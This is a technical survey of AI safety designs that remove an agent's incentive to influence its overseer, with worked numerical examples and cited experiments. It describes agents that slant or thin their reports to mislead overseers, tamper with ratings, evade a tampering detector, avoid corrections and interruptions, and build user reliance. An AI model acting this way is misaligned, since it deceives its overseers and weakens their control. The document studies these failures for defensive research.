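A reader's comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post about the recommender proposal, *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), shows how assuming fixed opinions changes what the system recommends. In the example, a site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves at the first link they don't follow. The user follows each cat link with probability 0.5. They follow a first panda link with probability 0.4, but reading that post makes them certain to follow every later panda link. Five panda posts therefore bring 2 clicks on average, compared with 0.97 for five cat posts. A system that calculates clicks as if the user's opinions stayed fixed gets only 0.66 for the panda posts, so it recommends cats.

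Some of the six are closer to being special cases than others. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) moved recommender systems between groups of users during training, so that no system would benefit from the changes it caused in its own users. Farquhar and colleagues call this a restricted policy baseline but list two differences. First, systems return to the same users every few steps, so moving them weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. Second, the groups become less alike over time, so a system's new users may no longer resemble the ones it just left.

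Each of these proposals removes the agent's incentive to influence some part of the environment, and each is safe only if that part is stable. According to Farquhar and colleagues, earlier papers had not acknowledged this assumption of stability.

### Two simulations

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in two small simulated environments in 2022. Neither test involved a language model or a human overseer.

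In the first example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of only 1 because the ice cream melts on the way. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward but clears the short route. The person's position is the delicate state, and the designers fix it at "on the path" when they score the agent's actions.

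An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short route, for a return of 10. The agent with the path-specific objective takes the long route, for a return of 1. Farquhar and colleagues also scored both agents on a return that subtracts 11 for barging, which neither had trained on. On that measure the ordinary agent gets −1 and the other gets 1. The path-specific agent is meant to get a low return on the original reward, because that reward leaves out something the designers care about.

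Farquhar and colleagues then gave the second agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short route because the way was clear. Its average return rose to 1.43, and its return with the penalty for barging fell to 0.9. They consider this flexibility an advantage, since an agent that never took the short route would score even lower. The same flexibility can be harmful when there is an overseer. If the overseer has mistakenly approved a faulty run for reasons unrelated to the agent, such an agent has no reason to correct the mistake and will use the approval.

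The second test used Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's simulation of content recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Small neural networks choose articles and receive a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. Training lasts 2,000 steps, and every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst. This selection favors networks that make their users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a service may try to win loyalty by being good but should not try to shape tastes.

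They changed only the score that decides which networks get copied, and tried all three baselines. The fixed state used the preferences from the start of training. The policy baseline simulated the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. In the state baseline, each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at every step. Over 100 random seeds, all three slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

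The drift slowed but did not stop. In this simulation, users grow fonder of whatever they see, so even random recommendations change their tastes. Accurate recommendations change them faster because they show each user the same topics more often. These preferences are manipulable but not stable. An overseer's vigilance could be similar. After a long series of accurate reports, an overseer may check less carefully, even if the agent has no incentive to cause this.

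### Harm without an incentive

As with the indifference methods, the path-specific objective favours frankness only because slanting lowers the agent's utility by 1. Suppose instead that the work of writing a frank report lowers the agent's utility by 0.5, while writing a thin report, which leaves out most of the detail, does not lower it. The overseer tends to read missing detail as good news, so a thin report raises the chance of "continue" from 0.6 to 0.85. The additional runs that continue as a result are all faulty.

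With frank reporting as the default, the agent scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5 for a frank report and 0.6 × 10 = 6 for a thin one, so it picks the thin report to save work. The human's expected payoff falls from 6 to 0.6 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 1. The agent has no control incentive on the overseer's decision and does not intend to mislead anyone, but it still misleads the overseer in every run where the thin report hides a fault.

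The path-specific objective still reduces the bonus needed to make the agent report frankly. An agent with the ordinary objective would expect 8.5 from the thin report and 5.5 from the frank one, so the designer would have to add a bonus of more than 3 for frankness. With the path-specific objective, any bonus above 0.5 is enough. But the designer must be able to recognise a frank report to reward it, and the method was supposed to help where that kind of specification is difficult.

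A path-specific objective can also make a good agent worse. An example is the agent whose reward is the human's payoff minus the cost of the agent's report.

| Agent's reward and objective | Frank report | Thin report | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for a continued run, ordinary | 5.5 | 8.5 | thin |
| 10 for a continued run, path-specific | 5.5 | 6 | thin |
| Human's payoff, ordinary | 5.5 | 1 | frank |
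| Human's payoff, path-specific | 5.5 | 6 | thin |

The path-specific objective removes this agent's reason to help the overseer catch faults, along with any reason to deceive the overseer. The only factor left in the agent's decision is the effort the work takes.

Informing an overseer usually takes more effort than leaving them uninformed, so an agent whose objective gives no weight to the overseer's beliefs will tend to leave them less informed. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar pattern in recommender systems, where the content that a user finds most interesting may also be the content that would radicalise them. The system selects this content because it is interesting, but the user's views change as reliably as if changing them were its objective.

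The stability assumption rules out such cases. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it may be reasonable for systems that designers can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward, and for systems that already withstand competing pressures, such as people's political preferences. They also say that one bad example can disprove stability, but that proving it seems hard because it is a matter of degree and depends on what behaviour is natural for the agent. The thin report disproves stability for an overseer who treats missing detail as reassurance. An overseer who stopped every run with a thin report would be stable in this respect, so it might be better for the designer to change the overseer's instructions than the agent's objective.

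### Stand-ins for the overseer's decision

The thin report causes harm even when the designer calculates the objective perfectly. Armstrong and Gorman describe a different failure, which occurs when the agent must learn the effect of the delicate state from data.

In one example, the operator of a mobile game wants players to buy expensive items. An algorithm chooses each new player's opponent. If the opponent wins with an expensive weapon, the player comes to overrate that weapon and buys it. To remove the algorithm's incentive to choose such opponents, the operator has it predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the items had not changed.

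This works if the choice is between opponents with two equally good swords, a plain one and an expensive one. Both matches teach the player the same thing about fighting and differ only in how they affect the player's ranking. If the expensive weapon is a mace instead, watching an opponent use it changes the player's ranking and also teaches the player how to use a mace. The algorithm must then predict what a player who has learned about maces but still has the original ranking would buy, and its data may include no such player. The data fit a model in which the ranking determines purchases and a model in which knowledge does equally well. If the algorithm learns the second model, holding the ranking fixed has no effect, and the algorithm keeps matching players with opponents who use the mace.

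The same ambiguity can arise in the reporting example. Every run with a "clear" report has continued and earned 10 before any penalty, and every run with a "worrying" report has stopped and earned 0. An agent could conclude that either the order or the report determines the reward. If it concludes that the report does, holding the order at its default changes nothing, so the agent expects 6 from a frank report and 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 from a slanted one. The agent then has an incentive to slant its report again, even though the designer removed the correct arrow from the diagram.

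The designer can settle the question by breaking the link between report and order in some training runs. One way is to let runs continue after a "worrying" report, but the human loses 20 on each faulty run. The human loses less if the designer instead stops a few runs after a "clear" report, since each good run stopped loses only 10. This is enough to show that a "clear" report earns nothing without permission to continue.

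More data may not help if the agent learns from unusual cases. In Armstrong and Gorman's example, the only players who see the mace in use and keep their original ranking might be artists who ignore a weapon's power and buy the mace for its looks. The algorithm would then choose opponents for everyone based on what artists buy.

Carey and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if one variable can act as a proxy for another. In reply to the post, the researchers behind the diagrams agreed that side effects remained possible. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater, because an agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. Another commenter suggested treating the player's knowledge as delicate too, but pointed out that every such addition makes the algorithm worse at its job, until it would do no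 better than picking opponents at random. For the reporting agent, the next variable to treat as delicate would be the report itself, which would leave the agent no reason to put anything useful in it.

### Choosing the default and the delicate state

The designer chooses the default action, but in the simplest cases the choice has little effect on the agent's behavior. With slanted reporting as the default, the order is "continue" in 90% of runs, so frank reporting scores 9 and slanting scores 8. With silence as the default, the overseer stops every run, so frank reporting scores 0 and slanting scores −1. The agent reports frankly in all three cases because the order and the penalty contribute separately to its reward.

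The default matters for decisions whose value depends on the order. Suppose preparing for a run reduces the agent's reward by 2 but adds 4 if the run continues. After a frank report, the run continues with probability 0.6, so preparing has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 2 = 0.4. An agent that takes silence as the default expects every run to stop, values preparation at −2, and never prepares. If preparing instead reduces the reward by 3, its expected value after a frank report is −0.6, but an agent that takes slanted reporting as the default values it at 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6 and prepares. A designer who wants competent work should therefore choose a default close to what the agent will do.

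In a long interaction, the baselines that Farquhar and colleagues define are reset to the current state at each decision. Any influence the agent has already had, by accident or as a side effect, therefore becomes part of the next baseline. For example, if a series of sparse reports has made the overseer complacent, the baseline for the agent's next decision includes that complacency. A fixed record from the start of training, like the one in the recommender experiment, avoids this problem but becomes less realistic as the overseer legitimately learns more.

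Choosing which variables to call delicate is harder. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as a complicated ethical decision. In their experiment, they let the recommender compete for users' loyalty, but someone who regards habit-forming services as manipulative would have protected loyalty as well. Similarly, a designer might mark the overseer's order as delicate and forget the overseer's trust. If gaining that trust brings the agent longer tasks and more reward, the agent still has a control incentive on it and may gain it by hiding mistakes.

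## Counterfactual oracles and feedback the agent cannot influence

A prediction can change the event it predicts. Suppose people ask an *oracle*, an AI system confined to answering questions, how likely the overseer is to stop another system by Friday. If nobody reads the answer, the overseer makes the usual checks and stops the system with probability 0.4. If the overseer reads "5%", they skip most of the checks and stop it with probability 0.05. If they read "90%", they look harder for problems and stop it with probability 0.9. Either answer would be accurate, but only because the overseer read it.

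An oracle rewarded for accuracy will prefer the reassuring answer to the alarming one, because a reassured overseer's decision is easier to predict. If a stop counts as 1 and no stop as 0, and the penalty is the square of the oracle's error, then an accurate forecast of p has an average penalty of p(1 − p). This is 0.0475 for the reassuring answer and 0.09 for the alarming one. The oracle gets no separate reward for keeping the other system running.

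Everitt and colleagues give the example of a respected oracle that predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, which scares off the investors who were keeping the company solvent. In their diagram, arrows run from the answer to the state of the world and from the state of the world to the oracle's reward. In the Friday example, the state of the world is the overseer's decision, so that decision meets the graphical criterion for a control incentive. The oracle also has this incentive under the example's numbers, since the average penalty would rise from 0.0475 to about 0.81 if the oracle answered "5%" but the overseer acted as they would after reading "90%".

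### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would lead its readers to release it, which would earn it the highest possible reward. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer removes the reason to give that answer, but it also removes any reason to be right. Their *counterfactual oracle* keeps a reason to be right. It works as follows:

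1. People ask about a quantity F that they will be able to measure later.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. Erasure, the event E, has a small probability.
4. If E occurs, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it.
5. If E does not occur, the oracle receives 0 and its episode ends. Only then do people read the answer.

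The reward is therefore

R = I<sub>E</sub> · S(F, o),

where I<sub>E</sub> is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise. S is a *proper scoring rule*, a rule under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it really expects. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², is one such rule.

The oracle always gets a reward of 0 when people read its answer, so only the cases where the answer is erased affect its choice, and in those cases the answer has no influence on F. Its best answer is E[F | E], the value it expects if nobody reads the answer. In the Friday example, that is 40%. The table assumes that an overseer who read "40%" would check a little harder than usual and stop the system with probability 0.55.

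| Answer | Chance of a stop if the overseer reads it | Average penalty if scored after reading | Average penalty if scored after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.3625 |
| 40% | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The oracle must be unable to affect the random draw. This scoring rule penalizes erased answers but not read ones, so an oracle that could affect the draw would try to avoid erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise assume that the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic scoring system.

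Everitt and colleagues use a separate diagram for each outcome of the random draw. Each diagram lacks one of the two arrows through which a self-fulfilling answer earned the oracle a reward.

| | Answer → overseer's decision | Overseer's decision → reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | present | present |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer read | present | missing |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer erased | missing | present |

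When the answer is erased, the overseer's decision still has value of control, since the oracle would score better if the overseer were more predictable. But the oracle has no control incentive on the decision, because its answer can't influence the overseer. In their companion paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues combine the two cases in a single diagram with two copies of the world. The answer affects the actual world, the reward depends on the copy in which nobody read the answer, and no arrow leads from the actual world to the reward.

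A counterfactual oracle has a path-specific objective whose default is that the overseer receives no answer. Designers can calculate this objective by experiment, which is not possible for path-specific objectives in general. In an erasure, the answer goes to the scorer but not to the overseer, so one run supplies both the actual answer and the overseer's default reaction.

### The cost of erasure and its limits

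If the system erases 1% of answers, it needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. Readers can use the other 99,000 answers, but the oracle learns nothing from them. Erasing 10% would cut the number of questions to 10,000, but readers would lose one answer in ten. A variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) confines erasures to a planning world, the model in which the oracle works out its answer. People then need not lose any real answers, but the oracle has to rely on its model of what happens when nobody reads its answers.

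The outcome must also be measurable when nobody has seen the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment after an erasure. The question "Should the overseer stop this run?" has no outcome to score, but "Would this run turn out to be faulty?" does. Measuring that outcome may mean letting the run continue, and in the reporting example the human loses 20 for each faulty run that continues.

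The oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer, which may differ from what happens when people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed profit. When the public saw it, the company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones. For this company, only a prediction of 10.5 would come true after publication, and a network scored on published predictions would have been rewarded for making it.

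Predicting what would happen if nobody read the prediction is useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help them prevent the predicted outcome. An overseer who learns that a fault will probably force a stop on Friday can repair the fault on Wednesday. For other questions, *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes asking for conditional predictions, which state what would happen if people took a given action. It also proposes training predictors in zero-sum competition to give them an incentive to be honest. The paper demonstrates this method only in a toy environment, and its theory assumes that all the predictors have the same information.

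Using several oracles can bring the influence back. Suppose that whenever the first oracle's answer is erased, people ask a second oracle the same question, also with a 1% erasure rate. The second oracle answers "40%", people nearly always read it, and the overseer stops the system with probability 0.55. The first oracle is then scored on an outcome that the second oracle's answer has influenced, so its best answer is about 55%. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle after an erasure. This rule is easy to follow in a laboratory but harder in an organisation where several teams consult similar systems.

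An oracle can also have an incentive to influence people if its objective includes rewards from later episodes, because an answer they read today can affect which questions they ask tomorrow, or how predictable they are when they ask. The guarantee that the oracle has no such incentive therefore holds only if its objective covers a single episode, which short-horizon training is meant to ensure.

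Even an oracle that meets all these conditions can harm its readers without aiming to. Suppose the overseer stops 40% of runs because 40% are faulty, and the oracle honestly forecasts a 40% chance of a stop. An overseer who takes any forecast below 50% to mean the run is safe will skip the checks and let every run continue. The human's expected payoff in the reporting example then falls from 6 to −2. The oracle had no incentive to cause this, but the overseer's vigilance was not stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense.

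### Limiting what an oracle can express

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list of answers that people consider safe. In the extreme case, it can only answer yes or no. No answer is erased, so the oracle can be scored on every question.

The restriction limits how much an answer can influence its reader, but the oracle still has an incentive to influence them. If the oracle may say only "stop" or "no stop" about Friday, "no stop" comes true with probability 0.95 and "stop" with probability 0.9, so the oracle again reassures the overseer. Because even a one-bit answer can be self-fulfilling, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not people hear it, and warn against questions where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

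In return, the low-bandwidth oracle can answer questions that have no clear outcome until people act on the answer. To choose among several research projects, for example, people can fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better they judge its choice to be. A counterfactual oracle could not earn a reward this way, because nobody would know which project it had chosen.

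People can also easily defeat the limit on length by combining answers. Suppose they trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and needs 10 bits. Two oracles could supply 5 bits each. This is safe if people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second, but if they can judge only the whole, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

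### Learning a goal from people

An overseer may stop an agent's runs and may also correct its goal. An agent that learns its goal from people while pursuing it can gain by influencing what they teach it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The parent's answer determines which career the child will value. Success is worth 10 to a child who values banking and 1 to a child who values medicine.

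If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact that the child can't change. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child chooses its goal by choosing whom to ask. It will ask the mother even if that lowers its reward by 1 whatever its goal turns out to be, because it would still get 9, compared with 1 for asking the father. An agent with one strict and one lenient supervisor would have the same reason to consult the lenient one.

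Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the reward function R depends only on the environment μ, so that for every history h of actions and observations

P(R | h) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The agent's actions can change how much it learns about μ, but not which reward function is correct given μ. A weaker condition, *unriggability*, requires only that the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. An agent can still manipulate a process that meets this condition. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded for its opponent's victory instead. Either way, it has a one-half chance of being rewarded for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the switch because losing on purpose is much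 easier than winning.

The counterfactual method used for the oracle can make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward people will write in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. If it is instead told to maximise the reward they would have written if they had never turned it on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

Armstrong and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent in a small grid world. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor". The ordinary agent avoided them because its goal would remain an even mixture of banking and medicine until it asked them. It went for the money instead. Its expected reward was 4.9, but its reward by the correct standard was −0.1. The counterfactual agent already had the answer the mother would have given, so it went for the stethoscope and received 0.9. The ordinary agent's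 behaviour is a simple form of avoiding an overseer who is about to correct it.

The main limitation is that people must settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while the agent is running to be riggable, yet overseers often need to make such changes.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) presents the counterfactual version as a diagram with two copies of the world. The agent's reward depends on the actual state and on the reward function that its user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the paper's example, an agent starts with a reward for collecting rocks, and its user intends to change this to diamonds. The safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would have made the change under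 that policy, so it collects diamonds and has no reason to avoid the user.

Such an agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it in the counterfactual world. Suppose the agent damages some equipment and the user responds by changing its reward function. The safe policy would not have caused the damage, so the user would not have made the change, and the agent keeps using the old function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest letting people replace the whole learning process, and designing the agent to ignore the prospect of replacement so that it has no reason to resist.

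### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Counterfactual reward requires a prediction of what people would have wanted. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes *decoupled approval*, which instead changes how the agent collects feedback. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other, called the *query*. Training then adjusts the policy using only the query's rating.

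For example, suppose an overseer rates frank reporting at 6 and slanted reporting at 0, but receiving a slanted report puts the overseer in a good mood that adds 8 to any rating they give. In ordinary training, the overseer rates the action the agent took, so frank reporting gets 6, slanted reporting gets 8, and the agent learns to slant. In decoupled training, if the agent slants half the time, the mood effect adds 4 on average to both ratings, so frank reporting gets 10 and slanted reporting gets 4. Frank reporting is still rated 6 higher, as it would be without the mood effect.

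Uesato and colleagues prove that, for a standard policy-gradient method, the average training update is the same as it would be with uncorrupted ratings. They also tested the idea in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The world stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, so an agent can falsify its ratings by pushing the blocks. A trained network gave the ratings instead of people.

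| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
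| Trained on rewards it could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement came before decoupling. All the approval agents maximise only the rating of their next action, so they have no reason to set up later chances to tamper. Among the Q-learning agents, the tampering rate was 26% with this change alone, down from 78%. Decoupling then roughly halved the rate for Q-learning and cut it by two thirds for policy gradients, down to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. The agent trained with a detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time until it could often tamper without setting the detector off, which supports the earlier objection of Soares and colleagues to penalties for deception.

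The guarantee assumes that tampering changes the ratings of all queries equally. Suppose that reading slanted reports makes the overseer like them, which adds 8 to the rating only when the query is about slanting. If the agent slants with probability p, slanting gets an average rating of 8p and frankness still gets 6. Once p exceeds 0.75, training pushes it higher. Decoupled approval therefore works if tampering raises all the overseer's scores equally, but fails if it changes which reports the overseer prefers.

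### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a broader form of the oracle idea in 2025 under the name *Scientist AI*. Its central component, the Predictor, estimates how likely statements are to be true and is meant to have no goals of its own. While the counterfactual oracle learns from real outcomes only after erasures, the Predictor's training never uses the effects of a deployed prediction as a reward. *AI Safety* (2026) calls this consequence-invariant training. The Predictor can forecast how an action would change the world, but causing that change would not improve its training score.

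*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) presents a formal argument that this is safe. Training pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that a rational observer would assign after seeing the evidence. A dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. The paper argues that such patterns are rare among the Predictors training could start from and that training does not directly reward them. Under these assumptions, it proves that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes more than a specified amount of harm when used with guardrails.

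The proof depends on the assumption that dangerous Predictors are rare. A causal diagram can't establish this, because it is a claim about how networks learn. The diagram does show that an incentive could return if developers trained several Predictors, released them and kept the ones whose forecasts led to the best results. The effects of predictions would then influence which Predictors were kept, even though they never affected the training score, much as in Krueger and colleagues' simulation of recommender systems.

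The lack of a stake in the outcome also applies only to the Predictor itself. In an example from *AI Safety*, a separate agent proposes installing a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the consequences. The agent built around the Predictor has a goal, so designers still have to check its incentives to influence its overseer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that its guarantees do not prevent people from using the Predictor inside an agentic system.

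### Reliance on advice

The danger is greater when the people who read the answers also determine the reward. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can only talk and a person who follows its advice in a fraction ε of cases. The adviser's own messages can raise that fraction:

ε<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − δ)ε<sub>t</sub> + η(1 − ε<sub>t</sub>).

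Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly a message builds it. A plain answer has η = 0. A flattering or engaging message has a positive η but is slightly less useful, so it lowers the person's approval by c in that round. Approval also rises with ε, because people who already defer to an adviser question it less.

In Oberman's minimal example, the person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 to them and an easy one worth 0. Without the adviser's influence, they always choose the hard task, but the adviser recommends the easy one in its messages. The person's reliance on the adviser, ε, starts at 0 and does not fade. A message that builds reliance loses the adviser 0.1 now and raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to its approval in every later round. The adviser values each round at 95% of the one before.

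In a session of 15 rounds, building reliance in the first round returns about 0.097 over the remaining 14. This is less than 0.1, so the best policy is to give plain answers throughout. In a session of 16 rounds, it returns about 0.102, so the best policy is to build reliance. If the relationship has no end, the adviser keeps building reliance until the person follows it in about 47% of cases, or about 90% if it values each round at 99% of the one before. The adviser's reward per round is the same in all these cases, which differ only in the length of the relationship and the adviser's patience.

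A safety check at launch would miss this. When ε is 0, no message can change what the person does. Later, a single message can shift the person's behaviour by at most the current ε, so each message passes a test that limits its influence to that level, even as ε rises. Oberman compares two other safeguards. A fixed cap on ε limits how much control the person can lose from then on, but may leave the adviser with a reason to build reliance up to the cap. Wiping the adviser's influence after a short enough session removes that reason, but a very trusting person may still follow harmful advice during the session. Neither safeguard reverses harm that has already happened.

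The model is a simplification that reduces trust to one number, assumes that reliance raises approval, and leaves out people who use the advice to form their own plans. Oberman has not tested it on people. Unlike the model's adviser, a counterfactual oracle gets no reward for an answer that people read, so it has no reason to make them dependent.

However, dependence can grow even when the adviser has no incentive to encourage it. Oberman notes that people's unaided skills may decline with disuse, and that neither caps nor resets prevent this. For a counterfactual oracle, the decline would also change what erasure measures. After a year of reliable forecasts, an overseer may have stopped making their own checks, and the erased cases would then show what that overseer does without help rather than what a practised one would do.

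## Training methods that ignore interruptions or later consequences

Path-specific objectives and counterfactual oracles remove an incentive by changing the agent's reward. A designer can also keep the environment and reward the same and change only the agent's learning rule. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and comes to favour those it credits with more reward. Learning rules differ in which later rewards they credit to an action, so two agents in the same environment can reach different conclusions about whether slanting a report increases their reward.

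Showing this requires a second step in the reporting example. The agent first writes its report, and its reward falls by 1 if it slants the report. It then chooses between continuing the run, for a reward of 10, and stopping, for a reward of 0. If the report is "worrying", the overseer overrides this choice and makes the agent stop.

*Q-learning*, a standard learning rule, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate towards

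r + γ max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and γ is a discount on later rewards, set to 1 here. By taking the maximum, Q-learning assumes that the agent will be free to take its best action next. Another standard rule, *Sarsa*, replaces the maximum with Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that actually comes next, even if the overseer forced it.

| Learning rule | Value of a frank report | Value of a slanted report | The agent learns to |
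|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | −1 + 10 = 9 | report frankly |
| Sarsa | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 | slant |

Sarsa ends up with the same payoffs as the original reporting agent. Q-learning ends up with the same payoffs as an agent with utility indifference, even though it receives no compensating reward for being stopped.

### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong worked out when a learner ignores interruptions in this way. In their example, a robot gets a reward of 1 for carrying a box into a warehouse and 0.6 for sorting boxes inside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts down the robot outside and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, which gives the robot more reason to stay indoors and sort, although its designers care more about the carrying.

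Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, not as an event in its environment. If π is the agent's ordinary policy and π<sup>INT</sup> is the policy people impose on it, such as standing still, then after a history h the agent takes action a with probability

θ<sub>t</sub> I(h) π<sup>INT</sup>(a | h) + (1 − θ<sub>t</sub> I(h)) π(a | h).

I(h) represents the call for an interruption and equals 1, for instance, when someone has pressed the button. θ<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to groups of agents, notes that this formula can make any policy interruptible but may change what the agents learn. A policy is *safely interruptible* if, for every I and π<sup>INT</sup>, some schedule of θ<sub>t</sub>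 rising to 1 lets it approach the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions. The environment must have finitely many states, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and rewards must be bounded. The learning rate must shrink at a suitable speed. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, however often people interrupt it, while gradually shifting towards the action with the highest estimated value.

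θ<sub>t</sub> starts below 1 because the agent must keep trying every action. If the override always worked, the agent would never find out what happens when it continues after a "worrying" report. One schedule that satisfies the proof sets θ to 1 − c/√n in a state the agent has visited n times. With c = 1, one interruption in a hundred still fails after 10,000 visits. In the reporting example, each failure lets a faulty run continue, and the human loses 20. To make the agent indifferent this way, the overseer has to accept a stop button that sometimes doesn't work. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

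*Safely Interruptible Agents* shows that Sarsa is not safely interruptible. In its counterexample, an agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying in one state, or 1 per step by also using a second state. People can interrupt it only in the second state, and an interrupted step earns 0. With a discount of 0.5, using both states has a total value of 2 without interruptions, compared with 1.8 for staying in the first. Once interruptions take effect at least half the time, using both states has a value of at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay in the first state, where nobody can interrupt it. *Safe Sarsa*, a slightly modified version, avoids this by updating its estimate with an action drawn from the agent's ordinary policy instead of the action the interruption imposed.

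Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the property for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. They offer this result as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. The result concerns the agent's average behaviour over unlimited time, so it does not rule out resistance while the agent is still learning.

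People sometimes want an agent to plan for interruptions. If they shut a robot down every night at 2 a.m., it should finish or secure its work beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong think this may require a completely different solution, and they also assume that the reward function is correct. Like the indifferent agents, the Q-learning agent in the table would slant its report if an honest one took more effort.

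### What each learning rule converges to

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) attributed the difference between the two rules to the fact that Q-learning is *off-policy* and Sarsa is *on-policy*. An off-policy algorithm can learn about one policy while following another, whereas an on-policy algorithm learns about the policy it follows. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this distinction does not predict which agents ignore interruptions.

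A *modified-action Markov decision process* adds one function, P<sub>A</sub>(a | π, s), to the usual model of reinforcement learning. The function gives the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. Because it depends on the whole policy, it can represent an overseer who checks how the agent would behave in other states before letting it act. It can also represent a damaged motor or a filter that blocks dangerous actions.

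An agent can get around such modifications in two ways. It can steer towards states where the modifications restrict it less, for example by hiding from the overseer or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call a tendency to prefer such policies an *adversarial state incentive*. It can also choose its policy so that the modification doesn't apply, for example by looking harmless to an inspector. They call this an *adversarial policy incentive*.

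| Learning rule | Policy it aims for | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | the best one, given the modifications | yes | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | one that allows for modifications at later steps but not at the present one | yes | no |
| Virtual Sarsa | the best one if there were no modifications | no | no |
| Q-learning | the best one if there were no modifications | no | no |

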